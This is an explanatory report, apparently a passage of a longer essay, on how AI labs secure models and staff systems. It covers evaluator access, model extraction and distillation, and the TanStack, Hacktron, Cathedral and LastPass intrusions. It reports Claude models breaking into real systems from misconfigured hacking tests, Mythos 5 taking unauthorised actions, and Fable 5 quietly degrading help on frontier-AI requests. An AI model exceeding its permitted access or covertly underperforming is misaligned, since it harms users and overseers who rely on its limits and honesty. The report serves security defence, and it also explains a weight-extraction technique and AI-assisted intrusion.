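| AL3, "white-box" | Full access to activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune | Comprehensive | A decision to release that depends on the result |

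Even black-box testers can learn a lot if the lab gives them a helpful-only model and turns off the classifiers. Reading the model's written reasoning helps them tell whether it can't solve a problem or is declining to. Fine-tuning the model lets them check whether a little extra training brings out an ability that ordinary prompts miss.

Time is often the scarcest of these. Charnock and colleagues note that the evaluation group Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their longest category for access time is more than 20 working days, which leaves time to fix a faulty test and run it again. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access for evaluators but doesn't define it, and Charnock and colleagues propose their access levels partly to help define the term.

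Under an arrangement called structured access, evaluators use the deeper tools through a special API, without needing a copy of the weights. An evaluator could submit a small program that looks for signs of deception in the model's activations and get back only its scores. Evaluators can also submit fine-tuning jobs, as the lab's own researchers can. The lab can set accounts to expire automatically, record every operation, require confidentiality agreements and provide a supervised reading room for the most sensitive documents.

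An evaluator could still misuse a helpful-only model or reveal weaknesses in the classifiers to others, and one who works for several labs may unintentionally carry knowledge between them. Charnock and colleagues think labs can probably manage these risks because other industries manage similar ones, though they rely more on this analogy than on trials. They also concede that enclaves and cryptographic methods, which could protect both sides' secrets, aren't yet efficient enough for large models.

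The most serious recorded problem with evaluations in 2026 came from misconfigured hacking tests, not from a dishonest tester. Claude models had got into real systems from such tests in three cases, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth. The same partner built all four tests, and the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. They were running without the usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard for such tests.

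Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth case. It then scanned roughly 481 million and found no others as severe. Anthropic says that in a separate incident at AISI, the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there. A lab that gives evaluators a model without its safeguards should therefore set conditions for their test environment as well as for their accounts. It could keep the unrestricted model switched off until someone has tried to reach the internet from the test machines and failed.

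### Losing a model's abilities through permitted requests

An outsider can also take something valuable from a model without breaking the controls on its weights. They can work out parts of the model from its outputs, which is called model extraction, or use those outputs to train another model to imitate it, which is called distillation.

Token probabilities make one kind of extraction possible, as Charnock and colleagues warn. In the last step before choosing a token, a typical model has a list h of d numbers that summarises the text so far. It multiplies h by a matrix W, which has one row for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary, to get a score for every token:

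z = W h

The vocabulary is usually much larger than d. It might have 100,000 tokens while d is 8,000. Every score list is then a combination of the same 8,000 columns of W, so no more than 8,000 of these lists can be independent of one another. An attacker who collects 10,000 complete lists can count the independent ones and learn d, which indicates the model's size. (Log-probabilities differ from the scores by a constant for each list, which can add at most one to the count.)

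The lists also reveal W, but only up to multiplication by an unknown invertible d × d matrix A, because replacing W with WA and h with A⁻¹h gives the same scores. W is only one layer of a model that may have a hundred, so the attacker still can't run the model. Labs can make the attack much harder by returning probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, or for none, and by limiting how many probabilities an evaluator may collect.

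Distillation causes a bigger loss. The imitator sends the model many prompts, saves the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. Answers that show the reasoning are especially useful because the new model can learn the steps as well as the result. The new model isn't a copy and will usually be worse on subjects the prompts didn't cover, but its developer avoids much of the research behind the original.

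In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this on a large scale. According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, aimed at Claude's coding and reasoning abilities. The figures come from a company accusing its competitors, but they show why the controls in the serving path had trouble. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, or 11 a day if spread over two months, which is well within what an ordinary user might send. A limit on outgoing data wouldn't have helped either. If the average answer had 1,000 tokens at 2 bytes each, all 16 million would total 32 GB, a small fraction of the size of a 1 TB model.

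A lab has to compare accounts to notice such a campaign. Thousands of supposedly unrelated customers may share payment details or internet addresses, follow the same daily schedule, or send prompts that fit one template. Zero data retention makes accounts harder to compare. Stricter identity checks make each new account more expensive to set up, but they also put off honest customers, and resellers can still pass requests through accounts that look legitimate. Claude has never been officially on sale in China, but developers there have long used such workarounds.

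A lab can also restrict the model's answers. Some labs show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, which leaves an imitator with less to train on. Anthropic went further and made Fable 5 give less effective help when it detected requests about developing frontier language models. At first the company didn't tell users when this happened. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reports that it apologised and made the limits visible after a huge outcry. Willison would have preferred the company to drop them altogether.

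Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thought Chinese developers "might find it nearly impossible now" to use Fable 5 to speed up their own work, but he said this within days of the release, before anyone could have measured the effect. Hidden limits are harder for an imitator to work around because the imitator can't tell which of the collected answers are bad. An honest researcher can't tell either, and may spend weeks on an experiment that fails because of deliberately poor advice. Visible limits let the researcher switch to another model, but they also show the imitator which prompts to rewrite.

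## What happens when a trusted device or account is taken over?

A lab's controls on staff access depend on the assumption that if a verified employee has logged in on a device the lab manages, the requests from that device are hers. This is nearly always true, but not when someone else's code is running on her laptop or someone has copied the credential it received at login. No check fails in these cases, because she did log in and the laptop is hers. She may not notice an infected laptop for months, though she'd notice a missing one within hours.

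### Code that runs as the employee

An operating system decides what a program may do mainly based on whose account started it. If a researcher installs a charting tool with malicious code inside, that code can usually read the files she can read and use the connections she has opened. Programmers' laptops are particularly valuable to attackers because they often store credentials for code repositories and cloud services, so that tools can log in without asking the owner each time.

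Her hardware security key doesn't help at this point, because the malicious code starts work after she has logged in. The key signs a random number together with the address of the site she is logging in to, so a fake login page can't use the signature. The device certificate and posture report don't help either, since the request comes from her own, fully patched laptop. Her behaviour might look different, but a patient attacker can keep to requests she'd plausibly make herself.

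A session token copied to another machine gives an attacker less than control of the user's laptop does. If the service has tied the token to the laptop, it does not work on the other machine. Otherwise, it works only until it expires. A 12-hour token stolen at a random moment has six hours left on average, and a one-hour token has 30 minutes. Malware that stays on the laptop can get around both limits by sending requests from the laptop itself or by copying the next token when the old one expires.

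In 2025, malware on one Nikkei employee's personal computer gave attackers the employee's login credentials for the Japanese media group's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. According to TechTarget's *Collaboration apps face security scrutiny*, the breach affected more than 17,000 Slack accounts and exposed names, email addresses and chat histories.

### Two OpenAI devices and a poisoned package

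Programmers usually rely on packages of code that other people have published. They download these from public registries such as npm, the main one for JavaScript. A single command downloads a package and any others it needs, and may also run scripts that come with them. In May 2026 attackers used the release process of TanStack, a set of open-source tools for building web applications, to publish malicious versions of its packages. These looked like routine updates, and a check of their origin would have confirmed that they came from TanStack.

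OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware infected two employees' devices and looked for credentials in source code repositories those employees could open. The attackers took what OpenAI calls limited credential material from some of these repositories, but no other code or information. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had misused the credentials, altered its software or reached customer data.

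The two devices lacked stricter package settings that OpenAI says would have prevented the download. OpenAI had begun introducing these settings in phases after an earlier incident involving Axios, a JavaScript library, but hadn't yet reached the two devices. The settings include a minimum release age, which blocks any package version released too recently. OpenAI says little about what protections the devices did have.

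A minimum release age is simple, and it works because other people often find a poisoned package quickly. If they usually need a day, a three-day wait keeps most such packages off the lab's laptops. The wait also delays urgent security fixes, so someone has to be able to approve those early. An attacker could write code that does nothing for the first week, though automated scanners may still find it by reading the code. OpenAI was also adding software to check where new packages come from. That helps against a stranger's lookalike package, but much less against a bad version that the genuine project has released.

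Large companies normally introduce new settings in phases, since a mistake could stop every programmer from working. OpenAI could still have kept any device without the new package settings out of the repositories that held its most valuable credentials. Google's BeyondCorp follows the same rule, giving a laptop more access only when its measured state is secure enough.

Those repositories contained signing certificates for OpenAI's apps. Operating systems use these certificates to check that an app comes from the company named as its developer, so an attacker who could sign apps with them could distribute a convincing fake version of ChatGPT. OpenAI says it replaced the certificates as a precaution, but it doesn't say clearly whether the attackers copied them. In one passage it says only that the affected repositories included certificates, and in another it says that the signing keys for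 Windows, macOS, iOS and Android "were impacted".

A lab can cancel a session token in seconds, but cancelling a signing certificate has side effects. Once OpenAI revoked its old certificate, macOS would block new downloads and first launches of genuine apps signed with it. The company therefore gave Mac users 30 days from its announcement, until 12 June, to update. Meanwhile, it arranged for Apple's automated check on new software, called notarization, to reject anything signed with the old certificate. A Mac would block a fake app by default, but a user could still override the warning. If OpenAI had kept its signing keys in a hardware security module, the malware would have found much less.

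Two things seem to have limited the damage. The malware ran under the employees' accounts, which could open only some of OpenAI's repositories. OpenAI also isolated the devices and accounts, ended the employees' sessions, replaced every credential in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted the release of new code. The statement that nothing else left the company is based on an investigation by an outside forensics firm that OpenAI hired but doesn't name, and outsiders can't check it.

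### From OpenAI's help forum to its code

In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron got into OpenAI employees' accounts without infecting any of the employees' devices. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), the researchers' own write-up and the main source, reports that they took control of OpenAI's public help forum and used it to enter several employees' ChatGPT accounts. At least one of these employees had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's repositories on GitHub, a service for storing code. The researchers used that connection to submit a harmless proposed change to OpenAI's main internal repository, and then stopped.

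Another company, Discourse, supplied the forum's software and hosted it. Visitors could log in with their OpenAI account through single sign-on, which lets one login work for many services. The forum relies on OpenAI's login system to identify visitors, but controlling the forum should not give anyone access to anything else. A fault in OpenAI's configuration made such access possible. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* reports that the researchers took session tokens from the forum's server and used them to impersonate an employee without going through a login screen.

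The Codex connection made the fault far more serious. An employee links a coding agent to the company's code once and then forgets about it, and from then on anyone who controls the employee's ChatGPT account can also reach the code. rootxharsh and colleagues say employees could have linked Slack and email in the same way, but they describe this as theoretical and did not test it.

Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, argues that security teams should separate what an agent may read from what it may change or merge into the shared code. A proposed change has no effect until someone merges it, and a lab can require a second person to approve the merge. Reading normally needs no approval, and a single large repository contains a lot to read. Plumb notes that the researchers stopped short of reading OpenAI's source code. Their intrusion therefore shows that outsiders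 could reach the repository, but not how much they could have learned from it or whether anyone at OpenAI would have noticed them reading.

The whole effort took less than 72 hours. On 25 July the researchers had control of the forum by 06:00 UTC and reported the problem to OpenAI within about four hours. That afternoon, after their first report, they entered the employees' accounts to show how serious the problem was. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the report. The researchers used Claude models for much of the work of finding and exploiting the forum's flaw. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) puts their spending on AI at under $3,000.

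The firm and OpenAI agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether the tests were permitted. Tom's Hardware describes the researchers as working under OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenAI paid them $6,500, but said that the programme explicitly excluded tests of the forum and that the award covered only the flaw on its own side. The exclusion is understandable, because Discourse ran the forum and OpenAI couldn't easily give permission to attack another company's servers. But it also meant that the programme discouraged outsiders from testing a system connected to OpenAI's own login service.

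OpenAI told Reuters, in the story that NDTV carried, that it had thanked the researchers and taken steps to make similar attacks less likely. That reply leaves open whether anyone else had used the fault before Hacktron found it.

### Anthropic's business software

The Washington Post reported on 26 October 2026 that Cathedral Systems, a cybersecurity startup a few months old, had entered Anthropic's internal systems. The Post had seen a draft of Cathedral's report. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports the company's claim that its AI agents took less than 12 hours to find paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. The agents exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. The vendors' names and the details of the flaws are not public, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic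 确认其内部系统遭访问*.

Anthropic had presumably checked its own employees and devices with care. But a sales or personnel tool needs access to some of a company's data, and the company usually grants it through a token stored on the vendor's servers. An attacker who controls the vendor's software can then do whatever Anthropic has allowed that software to do, even if no employee makes a mistake and no laptop is infected.

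A better documented case from June shows how this can happen. Attackers used an old credential to get into Klue, a company that sells business intelligence software, and stole the tokens its customers had issued to let Klue connect to their other services. *Klue breach impacts security firms* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that the attackers raided customers' Salesforce accounts and that at least five of these victims were security firms. It isn't known whether Cathedral used tokens of this kind.

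Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but disputes much of Cathedral's interpretation of it. The fullest summary of the disagreement is 凤凰网's Chinese-language article *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

- **Time.** Cathedral gives 12 hours. Anthropic says the researchers had first spent several days failing to break into its own software. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* tells this differently, with human researchers failing for days before the AI agents took over.
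- **Data.** Cathedral's draft mentions Slack conversations about advanced models. Anthropic speaks of a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, with business contacts and basic user records. It says the researchers saw no customer conversations with Claude, no code for its AI systems and no weights.
- **Conduct.** Anthropic accuses Cathedral of breaking the rules of its bug bounty programme and of failing to disclose everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to the absolute minimum.
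- **Importance.** Cathedral calls the result a wake-up call for every American company. Anthropic says it exaggerates the implications for national security.

Both companies have a reason to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells AI security tools to the US government and to businesses, and a frightening report is good advertising, as Infobae points out. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. The two accounts are mostly compatible. Agents could have found a way in within 12 hours after days of failure elsewhere, and a "limited set" of systems could include some revealing conversations. The accounts conflict over what Cathedral left out of its disclosure, which outsiders can't settle without its final report or Anthropic's logs.

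Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings at the Post's request. According to 凤凰网, he thought the researchers had found something significant. He also thought that connecting outside applications is hard for every company, but that Anthropic could have done better. His opinion probably deserves the most weight here because he had seen the draft and works for neither side, though Cognition also sells AI products.

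Anthropic told the Post that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, Anthropic also had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws. Infobae objects that detecting an intruder isn't the same as stopping one, since Cathedral still got to the salaries and transcripts. That is a fair criticism of the outcome, but it doesn't establish that the alarm was slow, because the agents spent the 12 hours searching for a way in rather than reading undisturbed. Anthropic disabled the affected products until their makers confirmed repairs.

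Eight weeks earlier, the company had announced that it was broadly tightening its security. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* lists stronger identity checks on internal services, fewer people and programs with access to the weights, and computing clusters that block outgoing traffic by default. The company also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. These are sensible ways to protect a model, but most of them do little to secure a personnel tool that has permission to read salaries.

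### LastPass and an engineer's home computer

The 2022 theft from LastPass, which makes a password manager, is the best-known attack on a company through an employee's home. Of the cases discussed here, it is also the most similar to a theft of weights. LastPass kept encrypted backups of its customers' data in rented cloud storage, and only four engineers had access to the decryption keys.

In August 2022 an attacker used a LastPass engineer's compromised company laptop to steal source code and technical information. LastPass thought it had contained the incident, but the attacker then targeted a second engineer at home, through a known flaw in media software on a personal computer. The attacker recorded the engineer's keystrokes and learned the master password to the engineer's LastPass work vault, which held the keys to the cloud storage and the backups.

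LastPass used multi-factor authentication, but an attacker still got into the vault. Britain's data protection regulator, which fined LastPass's UK company £1.2 million in 2025, found that the attacker had bypassed the authentication with a cookie that marked the computer as trusted. The cookie worked much like a stolen session token. Someone had passed the second check on that computer before, and the system accepted this as evidence of who was using it now.

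The attacker copied customers' vaults, in which the passwords were encrypted but the website addresses were not. The activity continued into October. LastPass said its logs didn't immediately show anything unusual because the attacker was using an engineer's valid credentials. The company learned of the problem when the attacker tried something those credentials didn't allow.

LastPass had followed much of the usual advice by encrypting its files and giving only four people the keys. But each of the four could use the keys alone, and at least one could open the vault containing them from a computer the company didn't manage. That concentrated the risk on a handful of home computers. A lab that cuts the number of people with access to its weights will have the same problem unless it also controls which machines they use.

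### Would an office have helped?

Working in an office would probably not have protected the two employees in the TanStack case. OpenAI doesn't say where they were working, but an office workstation can download a poisoned package as easily as a laptop in a hotel. An office would have helped only if its network had blocked the public registry and made programmers use an internal copy of packages that someone had already checked. A lab can impose the same rule on laptops anywhere.

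An office workstation would have blocked this route into LastPass, because the company is unlikely to have installed home media software on it. A company laptop used at home would also have blocked it, if no other machine could open the work vault. Working in the office doesn't protect against this route if the engineer also opens the vault on a home computer in the evening. The first LastPass intrusion started on a company laptop, so a managed device isn't enough on its own.

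An office can make a strict rule easier to keep. If the keys to the backups work only on a terminal in one room, nobody can open the backups from home, even in an emergency or with a manager's permission. This is part of the case for the SL5 draft's Red Zones. With an ordinary office network, whether the office is safer than home depends mostly on who manages the machine and what else runs on it.

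### Which controls would have worked

The table compares the four cases against six controls. The verdicts follow from the published accounts, and those on Cathedral are tentative because little is known about the flaws.

| | TanStack | Hacktron | Cathedral | LastPass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption that failed | An update from the real publisher is safe to run | Control of the forum gives no control of staff accounts | Connected business software acts only for the customer | Only the engineer uses the engineer's computer and vault |
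| Hardware login keys | Miss it: the malware ran after login | Miss it: the researchers bypassed the login | Probably miss it | Limit it, if each opening of the vault required the key |
| Device-bound tokens | Limit it: copied tokens fail elsewhere, but stored credentials still work | Stop it, if staff accounts accepted only company devices | Probably miss it: the vendor's server is the approved device | Stop it, if the vault accepted only company devices |
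| Allowlisted software | Miss it, unless the list covers each package version | Miss it: no employee device was involved | Miss it | Stop it on a managed machine; no effect on a private one |
| Short-lived credentials | Limit it | Limit it, if the link from Codex to the code expired | Limit it, if idle connections expired | Limit it: the storage keys would soon have stopped working |
| Separate administration machines | Limit it: no signing keys within reach of daily work | Miss it, unless the code was reachable only from them | Miss it | Stop it |
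| Two-party authorization | Limit it: protects releases, not reading | Limit it: protects merging, not reading | Miss it: nobody approves each reading of a chat | Stop it, if no engineer could use the keys alone |

Allowlisting protects programmers less than other staff. Programmers need tools that run downloaded code, so the list has to include those tools, which will run whatever a package contains. Anthropic blocks unapproved programs on employees' devices, which would stop many ordinary infections but not necessarily one that arrives in a package. A lab would also need a list of approved package versions and people to maintain it.

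Before issuing the device-bound token in the Hacktron column, the service has to check that the machine asking for it is in the company's inventory. If the service ties a new token to any machine that asks, an attacker who can trick the login system gets a token tied to the attacker's own computer. The check would also prevent staff from using their work accounts on private phones, which many of them would resent.

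None of the six would have done much against Cathedral. They govern employees and their machines, while the intrusion came through software that Anthropic had connected deliberately. The lab has to apply least privilege to the vendor's software as well. A tool that schedules interviews can read calendars without having access to Slack, and a sales tool doesn't need salary data. Someone also has to review the list of connected products and remove those that nobody uses, which is dull work that competes with a small IT team's other tasks. Similarly coarse permissions caused the Mythos Preview incident, in which a contractor's genuine login gave access to a model it should not have.

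### No confirmed theft of weights

None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. Infobae describes a lab as two companies, one that closely guards its models and one that handles payroll and Slack messages with the same tools as any other business. It concludes that the defences around the models repelled the recent intrusions. The description is good, but the conclusion is too strong, because Hacktron stopped voluntarily and the TanStack malware collected credentials and wasn't built to find a model. Cathedral's failed attempts on Anthropic's own software are some evidence of strong defences, though the published accounts don't say that it ever tried to reach the weights.

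An intruder can steal valuable information without reaching a company's models. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) reports that in early 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Reuters adds that the details concerned GPT-4, and OpenAI says the hacker saw only Slack channels that were open to the whole company. Anyone who takes over a single employee's account can read such channels, and OpenAI had hundreds of employees by then.

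An attacker can also use credentials found in the second company to get into the first. People paste passwords and keys into chats and code, and the attacker in the LastPass case went directly from an engineer's vault to the company's most sensitive files. A lab should therefore search its chats and repositories for credentials that give access to anything near the weights, and replace any it finds.

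The TanStack case also raises a problem for two-party authorization, because one attack infected two employees' devices. If one device belonged to an engineer who may request a copy of the weights and the other to the colleague who approves such requests, malware could submit a request from the first and approve it from the second without either person taking part. The two infections wouldn't be independent, since engineers on one team tend to install the same updates. Requiring a touch on a hardware key for each approval makes the attack harder, unless the approver touches the key out of habit. It is safer to accept approvals only from a separate machine that has no programming packages and shows the approver what they are about to allow.
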